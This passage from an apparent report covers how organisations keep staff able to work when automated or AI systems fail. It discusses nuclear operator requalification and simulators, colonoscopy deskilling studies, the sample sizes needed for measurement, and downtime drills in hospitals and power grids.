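The plant would exceed the threshold in about 11% of years even if its crews' ability did not change. If their chance of failing doubled from 10% to 20%, it would still exceed the threshold in only 34% of years. A manager should therefore look at several years of crew results, and at which events caused the failures, before deciding that training has improved or declined.

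A low failure rate may also mean that the test was easy, since plants write and grade these tests themselves. To guard against this, NRC inspectors review at least ten individual tasks and four scenarios. They look for tasks that are too easy or too hard, missing standards, and wrongly chosen critical tasks. They raise a concern if more than 20% of the tasks or scenario events have flaws.

Crews in the tests also expect something to go wrong, as drivers do in takeover experiments, and this limitation is harder to remove. The results are therefore better evidence of how crews respond to a failure than of how soon they would notice one.

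### What the simulator must reproduce

Most of these tests depend on a plant-referenced simulator, which models a particular plant. It copies the control room, including the consoles, and lets the crew use the plant's procedures. According to the NRC working draft, examiners can make pass or fail decisions with confidence because the test conditions differ so little from the operators' real workplace.

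A simulator must look like the control room and respond to the operators' actions as the plant would, both in normal running and in the accidents it was designed to cover. Applicants for a licence must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the balance that determines whether the nuclear reaction grows or dies away). If they do this on a simulator, its model of the reactor core must match the plant's most recent load of fuel.

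The plant must test the simulator throughout its life by comparing it with actual or predicted plant behaviour. It has to correct the discrepancies it finds and let NRC inspectors see any test failures it hasn't yet fixed. It keeps each set of results for four years, or until newer results replace them.

Engineers can compare the simulator with plant recordings for a routine power change, but only with predictions from other models for an accident that has never happened there. If a prediction is wrong, a simulator that matches it can mislead the crew. Real disturbances let engineers check the simulator against something that happened, and the 2009 edition of the industry's simulator standard added a section on testing after such events.

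An inaccurate simulator model can make operators worse at their job. Suppose a valve takes 20 seconds to open in the plant but only 5 in the simulator. After ten seconds with no response, a crew trained on the simulator may decide that the real valve has failed and open a second one. Both valves then open, giving twice the intended flow. The annual test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the crew's timing is right for the simulator. If the plant timed a credited manual action on the simulator, the same error would make that action look faster than it is.

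### Misleading displays and lost procedures

Several required exercises involve equipment that gives operators wrong information or none. Every two years, crews practise responding to a failed nuclear instrument, the loss of one channel of the protection system and a malfunction in an automatic control system. In many such cases, they can compare the faulty reading with those from instruments that still work.

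A shared fault in a digital display system could be much harder to handle, because many readings might freeze or become wrong together. The list of 27 items does not include this failure, although a plant can add it to its own programme. The airline pilots in Casner's study had the same difficulty when all their airspeed readings were wrong. A useful nuclear exercise would keep the screens on and the numbers plausible, and require the crew to find an independent reading.

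NRC inspectors check that operators keep track of which step of a procedure they have reached. A crew using paper can mark each step as it goes. A computerised procedure can keep the crew's place automatically and show the readings that each step needs, but if the software fails halfway through, the crew has to find the same step on paper and collect the readings itself.

A plant could measure this by giving comparable crews the same scenario in three forms. For example:

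| Procedure | Time to finish | Steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper throughout | 20 minutes | 2 |
| Computer throughout | 16 minutes | 1 |
| Computer fails halfway, then paper | 25 minutes | 4 |

In these invented results, the computer is better than paper as long as it works. But a plan that assumed 20 minutes for paper would be too optimistic, because crews would lose time and miss steps while switching. The plant should therefore test the change from computer to paper as well as each method on its own. It should also vary when the computer fails, or crews will learn to mark their place just before it happens.

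### Changes to the rules in 2026

The NRC publishes an optional guide to help plants meet its simulator requirements. The current edition, Revision 4, appeared in 2011 and accepts the 2009 industry standard, which the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* describes as only one way to comply. On 15 April 2026, the agency asked for comments on Revision 5, which would endorse the standard's 2018 edition. Comments were due by 15 May, according to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026). The revision still appeared to be a draft in early December.

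Cuts to inspection may affect operator training more than the new guide does. On 25 March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme. Together with earlier efficiency measures and proposed cuts to security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the changes narrow the two-yearly inspection of operator requalification. The earlier procedure allowed about 96 hours for that inspection and required at least two inspectors.

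The NRC justifies the cuts by citing better plant performance since 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also accredits training programmes. The vote does not remove the annual test, but plants set and grade it, so less inspection makes it easier for a gradual fall in standards to go unnoticed.

More changes may follow. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules for existing plants and new reactors. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of a final rule on these subjects.

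### What transfers to learned models

Nuclear trainers have written emergency procedures, a plant whose design is largely fixed, and a simulator that engineers have tested. Many services that run on learned models have none of these, so their managers would learn less from a simulator test.

Without a procedure, it is hard to say whether someone has failed, because two experienced fraud analysts may disagree about whether to release a payment. A bank can reduce this problem by first writing rules for taking over from the model, such as which signs should make an analyst stop trusting it and whom to call. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a July 2026 draft, offers a method for this in which trainers analyse the job, choose the tasks that need training, set objectives and decide how to measure performance. The bank could do all this before building a simulator.

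Training simulators are harder to keep up to date when the systems they imitate change often. Staff at a nuclear plant plan refuelling in advance, so they know when to update the simulator's core. A bank's supplier may replace its model without warning, and the bank's staff will then be practising with the behaviour of a model the bank no longer uses.

Testing the simulation is also harder. Engineers can calculate how pressure falls after a pipe breaks, but no physical law determines how fraudsters will react when a bank changes its checks. The bank can avoid this difficulty by replaying old cases, but only if an analyst's decision doesn't affect what happens next, as it does when a blocked fraudster tries another account.

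Some of the nuclear method works without a simulator. A bank could keep a record for each person and require recent practice, as the NRC does with its quarterly shifts. An analyst who had sorted no alerts unaided that quarter would not count towards the fallback team until they had completed a supervised session. The bank could also easily retest people on different cases after a failure and have an outsider review the tests. It would have to decide how much practice to require, because the NRC's 56 hours are for a different job.

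### A simulator for an AI-run service

The fraud desk that sorts 4,000 alerts a day shows what a useful simulator would need:

| Part | At a nuclear plant | At the fraud desk |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | A copy of the control room | The usual screens, case files and telephone calls |
| Events | Calculated plant behaviour | Old alerts with known outcomes, arriving at a realistic rate |
| Automation | Control systems that can malfunction | The current model's scores, with outages, delays and errors |
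| Updates | New core data after refuelling | New scores after every model change |
| Validation | Comparison with plant data or predictions | Comparison with analysts' speed and accuracy in real work |

Realistic wrong outputs are the hardest part to produce. The bank could replay mistakes that the model really made, or give a separate copy of the model damaged data, such as payments with the customer's history missing, and record the results. If an instructor types in absurd scores, analysts learn to recognise only those. If the model normally explains its scores, the exercise should include its explanations for the wrong ones, since a convincing explanation may lead an analyst to accept the error.

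The errors must also appear at a believable rate. Suppose the model normally gives a wrong score on 1% of alerts. If 30% were wrong from the start of an exercise, analysts would soon distrust every score, which is not what they need to learn. The exercise could instead begin with 100 alerts at the normal error rate and then introduce a fault that makes a fifth of the scores wrong. The critical task might be to stop the model's automatic releases within 50 alerts of the fault, by which point analysts would have seen about ten wrong scores.

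Some sessions should contain no fault at all. Otherwise, an analyst could pass by stopping the model every time. Imagine two analysts who each complete 16 sessions, four of them without a fault:

| Analyst | Stopped the model in time, out of 12 faulty sessions | Stopped it unnecessarily, out of 4 normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 0 |

Analyst A stopped the model in every session, and so showed no ability to tell a fault from normal operation. Analyst B missed three faults and needs more training, but can tell the difference most of the time. If the bank graded only the faulty sessions, A would score higher than B. Fault-free sessions also make the exercise a little more like a real shift, because analysts can no longer be sure that something is about to go wrong.

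Finally, the bank has to check the simulator against real work. It expected fixed rules to leave 1,600 alerts a day for people after it lost its model, with each analyst clearing 40. If analysts clear 60 a day in the simulator, the bank might conclude that it needs 27 people instead of 40. But they may be faster only because nobody telephones them and every file opens immediately. The bank should not use the simulator to decide how many people to keep ready until it has added those delays and analysts' speed in the simulator matches their speed in real work.

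## Measuring whether AI use weakens unaided work

A bank that tests its analysts on a simulator learns which of them can now sort alerts without the model. To tell whether using the model has made them worse at it, the bank also needs to know how well they sorted alerts before they had the model, or how well similar people sort them without ever having had it. Most research making this comparison comes from short online experiments and from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

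### Three effects behind one low score

An analyst who does badly with the model switched off may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may be trying less hard because help is usually available.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for skill decay, such as airline pilots' apparent loss of navigation skill. Comparing current test results with earlier ones reveals the loss. In principle, the employer can easily remedy it by restoring the practice that AI displaced.

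A recruit who has always worked with a model has no earlier unaided result to compare against, so the bank would have to compare recruits who trained with the model to recruits who trained without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to tell from data on AI use how people apply skills they already have than whether newcomers are building them. The bank could therefore record steady output for years while its recruits learned little.

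Effort can fall within minutes and may recover just as fast. More practice would do little for an analyst who can already do the work. Having analysts record their own decision before they see the model's score may help more.

| Effect | Test that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | The same people working unaided, before AI and after months of using it | Regular unaided practice |
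| Never acquiring it | People trained with AI and people trained without it, all working unaided | Training that gives hints, or that teaches the task before introducing AI |
| Trying less hard | The same people on ordinary unaided cases and on a test that they know counts | Recording a decision before seeing the AI's |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known field evidence comes from four Polish centres. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, depending on the date.

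The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with examinations from the three months after, using only days when the AI was off. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the tool. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

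Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All four centres declined, but by very different amounts:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-off days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
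| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the combined rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Discarding the worst centre after seeing the results would be unfair, but the overall finding depends heavily on one clinic.

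### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Here the workload rose by 74%, from 795 examinations to 1,382, of which 734 used AI. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists.

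Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier and more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether the doctors hurried.

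The patients differed too. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that unrecorded differences probably remain, and that the study does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

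For 37% of patients, the records don't give the reason for the examination, which could matter a good deal. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier growths and 30% of those with symptoms. At rates like these, if the share of patients under surveillance fell by 10 percentage points and the share with symptoms rose by the same amount, detection would fall by about 2.7 points without any doctor getting worse.

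The examinations done with the AI on also make the study harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful on all days, or perhaps the patients or the workload lowered detection whether the AI was on or not.

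*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the study's secondary measures did not decline significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but doctors found so few that a fall of a fifth could have gone undetected.

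Some doctors questioned the study's interpretation rather than its numbers. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

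### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss, or a gain

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) reported the opposite pattern over a longer period. It followed doctors at a Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI installed in half the examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked each group of doctors with a running total of results above or below target. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced improved in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

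The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so three more years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study was done at one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its research team.

The two groups of patients may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. The Japanese team replied that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier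 cause. If so, the matching did not make the groups fully alike, which weakens any comparison between the rooms. However, the evidence on deskilling comes mainly from changes over time within the rooms without AI.

The Norwegian trial is the closest to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

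| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group's later unaided results differed significantly from its initial ones, but for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but doesn't rule out a slightly smaller one. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

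The trials also measured unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once AI is removed. That would fit reduced effort better than lost skill, because doctors who expect the AI back tomorrow have less reason to search hard today. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, so a decline confined to them would not show up.

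AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each then performed 1,000 examinations unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Those trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps a habit they picked up from frequent alerts. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%, so differences between the individual doctors could easily explain the five-point gap.

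### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems because chance decides who gets AI. However, most last less than an hour, so they can reveal reduced effort or poor learning but not the decay of a professional skill.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems. Some could use a chatbot that already had the answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic asked software engineers to complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone on what they had learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a game in which players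 compete to hold as many of 64 discs as possible.

| Experiment | People compared | AI use before the test | Unaided result: AI group, then others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 | 12 fraction problems | 57% solved, 74% solved |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | 11 fraction problems | 71% solved, 77% solved |
| Software trial reported by Lenharo | 52 | One coding task | 50% on the quiz, 67% on the quiz |
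| *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* | 211 | One round of a game | No reliable difference |

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying from the chatbot. The second experiment used a fair test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

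Participants could also skip problems, and they earned a flat $3.40 however many they answered correctly, so skipping is a fairly direct sign of giving up. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, and the difference was not significant. A doctor treating a patient has much stronger reasons to persist than these participants had.

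How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people given the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the chatbot solved 89%. The three groups had scored about the same beforehand, but people chose their own approach, so the figures do not prove that hints are better. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse alone. A tutoring version that guided students reduced the harm.

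A good result with AI is a poor guide to unaided performance. In the disc game, players with AI held 27.3 discs on average and players without it held 21.5, but those who did best with AI tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.31). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

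Evidence from radiology and writing is more limited. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support, which suggests that they made less effort. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues had eight trainee radiologists assess 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on demand and with AI built into their usual software. This design allows a comparison of different ways of offering help, but testing eight people on one task provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. Zhou mentions a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had the lowest brain activity on one measure of engagement. Low activity is unsurprising while a chatbot drafts the text, and it does not establish that anyone will write worse without it.

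To study longer periods, researchers have to rely on observation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the paper associates with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most of the programmers, but not among those linked to elite contests that prohibit AI. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used conventional accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost access to the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is the clearest case here of people losing a skill through years of disuse, although the software was not a learned model.

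### How an organisation can measure its own staff

A hospital can avoid several weaknesses of these studies by collecting baseline data before it introduces AI. It should record each doctor's unaided detection rate, inspection time and workload, and the reason for each examination. Old records can serve as the baseline if they contain these details.

Next, it should introduce the AI to half the doctors, chosen at random, and let the others wait. Suppose detection without AI falls from 28% to 22% among doctors who use AI on other days, and from 28% to 25% among those still waiting:

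effect of AI use = (22 − 28) − (25 − 28) = −3 points

Half the apparent loss would then have another cause, such as a busier clinic. The Polish study had no waiting group, so it could not subtract losses from other causes.

Once a hospital starts using the AI, a computer should choose at random which sessions run without it, because doctors given the choice may switch it off for easy patients. Some patients in those sessions may miss out on a benefit, so the hospital should run only as many as it needs to measure unaided work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators.

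Whoever scores the results should not know whether the AI was on. A pathologist can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but only if the doctor found and removed it. To count missed growths, the hospital needs a second expert to watch recordings with the AI's markings removed. At the bank, an investigator could judge old alerts without seeing who released the payment or what score the model gave.

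The hospital should also report results for novices and experts separately. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised detection among inexperienced doctors but had no measurable effect among experienced ones, and a single average would have hidden this difference. Novices also improve with ordinary experience, so it is fairer to compare them with earlier trainees after the same number of examinations.

### How many examinations it takes

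Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall from 28% to 22%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula gives the number of unaided examinations it needs in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 814

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after, 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and 0.84 the chance of detection. The hospital needs about 814 examinations before AI and 814 afterwards. A Polish centre carried out about 200 in the three months before AI, so one centre would need a year just for the baseline. The second period takes longer, because only some examinations are unaided:

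| Share of examinations without AI | Unaided examinations per quarter | Time to reach 814 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1 year |
| Half | 100 | 2 years |
| One in five | 40 | 5 years |
| One in ten | 20 | 10 years |

In ten years many of the doctors will have left and the AI will have changed several times. Smaller losses take even longer to detect. Detecting a fall of three points instead of six requires about 3,400 examinations in each period, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Adding a waiting group roughly doubles the number needed in each group. The formula also treats examinations as independent, so a hospital with only a few doctors needs even more, since their performance may change by different amounts.

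The Polish team could find an effect so quickly because four centres together can collect 800 examinations in a quarter. The reassuring result from Norway is weaker evidence because, by the same formula, the study had too few examinations. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 per phase would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370. They analysed about 1,050 per phase for the experienced doctors and fewer for the others.

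A small department can get an answer sooner by testing doctors on recorded clips, each with a polyp that experts have confirmed, because every clip tests detection, while most real examinations contain no adenoma to miss. If doctors normally spot 80% of the polyps, the department needs about 290 viewings in each period to detect a fall to 70%. Ten doctors watching 30 clips each would provide 300. The second set should contain different clips of similar difficulty, plus some without polyps so that nobody scores well by reporting one every time.

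Clips don't test how well a doctor handles the camera, and doctors who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual. This makes the clips useful alongside the AI-off sessions. If clip scores hold steady while detection in AI-off sessions falls, the doctors can still recognise polyps, and the hospital should look at effort and workload before paying for retraining. If both fall, lost skill is much more likely.

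### Deciding when to act

The hospital should choose its action threshold before it sees any results. Suppose it reviews every 200 AI-off examinations. At the old rate of 28%, it would expect doctors to find adenomas in 56 of them. The probabilities below are approximate:

| Act if doctors find adenomas in | False alarm if the rate is still 28% | Chance of noticing a fall to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examinations or fewer | 19% | 87% |
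| 47 or fewer | 9% | 72% |
| 44 or fewer | 4% | 53% |

A threshold of 44, which is 22% of 200, would miss a real fall almost half the time. The hospital could instead use two thresholds. At 50, it would check inspection times and test the doctors on clips, so a false alarm would waste little effort. At 44, it would schedule supervised unaided practice without waiting for several more years of data.

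## Running drills with the system switched off

A hospital whose doctors all work well without AI can still struggle when its computers stop. Somebody has to recognise the failure, find the paper forms, call in extra staff and decide which patients can wait. A drill tests whether people can do all this together.

### Four activities that people call a drill

| Activity | What people do | What it can prove | What it leaves untested |
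|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Talk through an imagined failure | The plan has no obvious gaps, and people agree on who decides | Whether anyone can do the work, and how fast |
| Simulation | Work on invented or old cases | Speed and accuracy in the conditions simulated | A real day's volume and interruptions |
| Test of backup equipment | Start the spare server or restore the data | The equipment works, and how long the switch takes | Whether staff can work while they wait |
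| Live period without the system | Do real work by hand | Capacity and error rate at that volume, for that long | Longer or busier failures |

Restoring a server does not show that staff can work without it, but organisations still need to test the equipment. In November 2017, a planned 44-hour upgrade at three Swedish emergency departments grew into 96 hours without electronic records because the servers could not handle the new version. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) reports that clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organisation rejected the idea, mainly for lack of resources.

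A live drill gives the best evidence but carries the most risk, since mistakes affect real patients or customers. It makes sense only after a discussion has settled the plan and a simulation has shown that staff can follow it.

### Downtime drills in US hospitals

*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years. Every failure forced an emergency department to close, although staff resolved 92% of them within hours.

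The current US advice on preparing for such failures is ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), from the federal office that coordinates health technology:

| Preparation | ONC's advice |
|---|---|
| Downtime drill for staff | Unannounced, at least once a year |
| Paper forms | Enough in each care area for at least 8 hours |
| Read-only copy of the records | Update it at least hourly and test it weekly |
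| Off-site backup of the data | Test a complete restoration monthly |
| Spare site that can run the whole system, for large hospitals | Test it quarterly |

These preparations can fail because of small details. The read-only copy may need a different password from the everyday system, and clinicians must be able to find that password. Managers also need a way to announce the failure without using the failed network, such as a chain of mobile phone calls.

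The guide is voluntary. ONC marks training and testing staff for downtime as a federal requirement, but the yearly unannounced drill is its suggested way to do that. Separate federal rules require hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, to hold two emergency exercises a year. One may be a discussion, and neither has to involve a computer failure.

A yearly drill also reaches few people. If a ward has four teams and each drill involves only one, each nurse takes part about once every four years. ONC warns that many organisations probably employ people who do not know how to work on paper.

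None of the guide's 13 recommended practices covers a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. The guide is part of ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), a series that puts its new advice on AI in a separate guide to organisational responsibilities.

### Delays, errors and deaths in real outages

The three Swedish departments used the same paper sheets during the outage but had different substitutes for the electronic list of patients:

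| Hospital | Substitute for the patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, normally | Median stay, during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared digital list | One full team | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

At Norrköping, the number of patients per bed more than doubled, from 0.71 to 1.59. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the missing list partly caused the increase, but the hospitals also differed in size and layout, so the comparison cannot prove it. A whiteboard is still worth having because it is inexpensive.

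A drill should record the strain on staff as well as the effect on patients. During the shutdown in Motala, patients stayed only about four minutes longer, but the share of staff ratings that showed a high workload rose from 23% to 41%. Staff had known about the planned part of the shutdown for more than a month, so an entirely unexpected one might have been worse.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays, causes longer outages. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied its effects on US hospitals. An earlier manuscript by McGlave and colleagues describes the method, which compared each of 163 hospitals hit in 74 attacks with others in the same state but outside its local market. The published results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), show that the number of patients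 treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 did.

Those patients were all on Medicare, and their hospitals could lose imaging, laboratory and telephone systems as well as records. Losing a single AI tool would usually do much less harm. The effect also varies between attacks. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted only about 6% fewer patients a day.

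Errors are harder to count than delays. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, includes reports of laboratory specimens with the wrong names and of clinicians reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy at admission, colleagues on the ward were unlikely to discover it later. A drill can test for this by including a patient whose allergy appears only in the read-only copy.

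### Rehearsing three days without computers

Ulm University Hospital in Germany prepared for eight months before its first exercise of this kind. Staff in each department identified the work that depended on computers and worked out how to do it on paper. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of units with a written plan for an IT failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%.

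In May 2022, the pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computer centre rehearsed a 72-hour failure in three hours, while the hospital's crisis team directed the response. Pfenninger and colleagues expect departments to fall to between a quarter and a third of normal capacity in a real failure. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, proved the most resilient unit.

Participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 85% but their own and the hospital's readiness at only 34%. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that the preparation had improved resilience more than the exercise itself did. An organisation that runs a drill without the preparation would therefore lose much of the benefit.

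### Losing the control centre of a power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that run the grid. Its *EOP-008-2* requires a company that loses its main control centre to have its backup fully working within two hours. The previous version, *Standard EOP-008-1*, set out a yearly test in which the company measures how long the switch takes and then runs on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup centres must not depend on each other.

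FERC, the US energy regulator, has also approved standards on restoring power after a blackout. Together they require:

| Activity | How often |
|---|---|
| Test of the plan for losing the control centre | Every year |
| Restoration drills run by each regional coordinator | Two a year |
| Invitation to each transmission operator in the restoration plan to join a drill | At least once every two years |
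| Restoration training for control-room operators | Every year |
| Two hours of training for field crews with unusual restoration tasks | Every two years |

NERC once required each control-room operator to complete 32 hours of emergency training a year. Since 2016, companies have had to base training on an analysis of the job, and many must use simulators. Companies can therefore match training to the work, but they are harder to compare.

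Field crews may have to restore power by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. On 23 December, attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers, and the power was back within about six hours.

The attackers had also damaged the equipment that carried remote commands to the substations. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, and that workers had to operate the breakers at 16 substations by hand. A plan that covered only the outage would have ended the first evening and left out the manual work that followed.

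The crews could restore supply because the breakers still had manual controls, which the crews could reach and knew how to use. Zetter reported that experts worried many US systems lacked such a manual backup. The case is strong evidence for keeping those controls, but it doesn't show how much rehearsal crews need. Two hours of training every two years seems like little preparation for two months of manual work.

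### Exercises in the financial sector

Many British banks are confident about AI failures that they have hardly rehearsed. KPMG (2026) surveyed 150 UK banking executives, and 93% believed that they could keep the business running through a large AI disruption. But 47% had carried out only one scenario test for the failure of AI systems, and 26% had carried out none. These groups must overlap:

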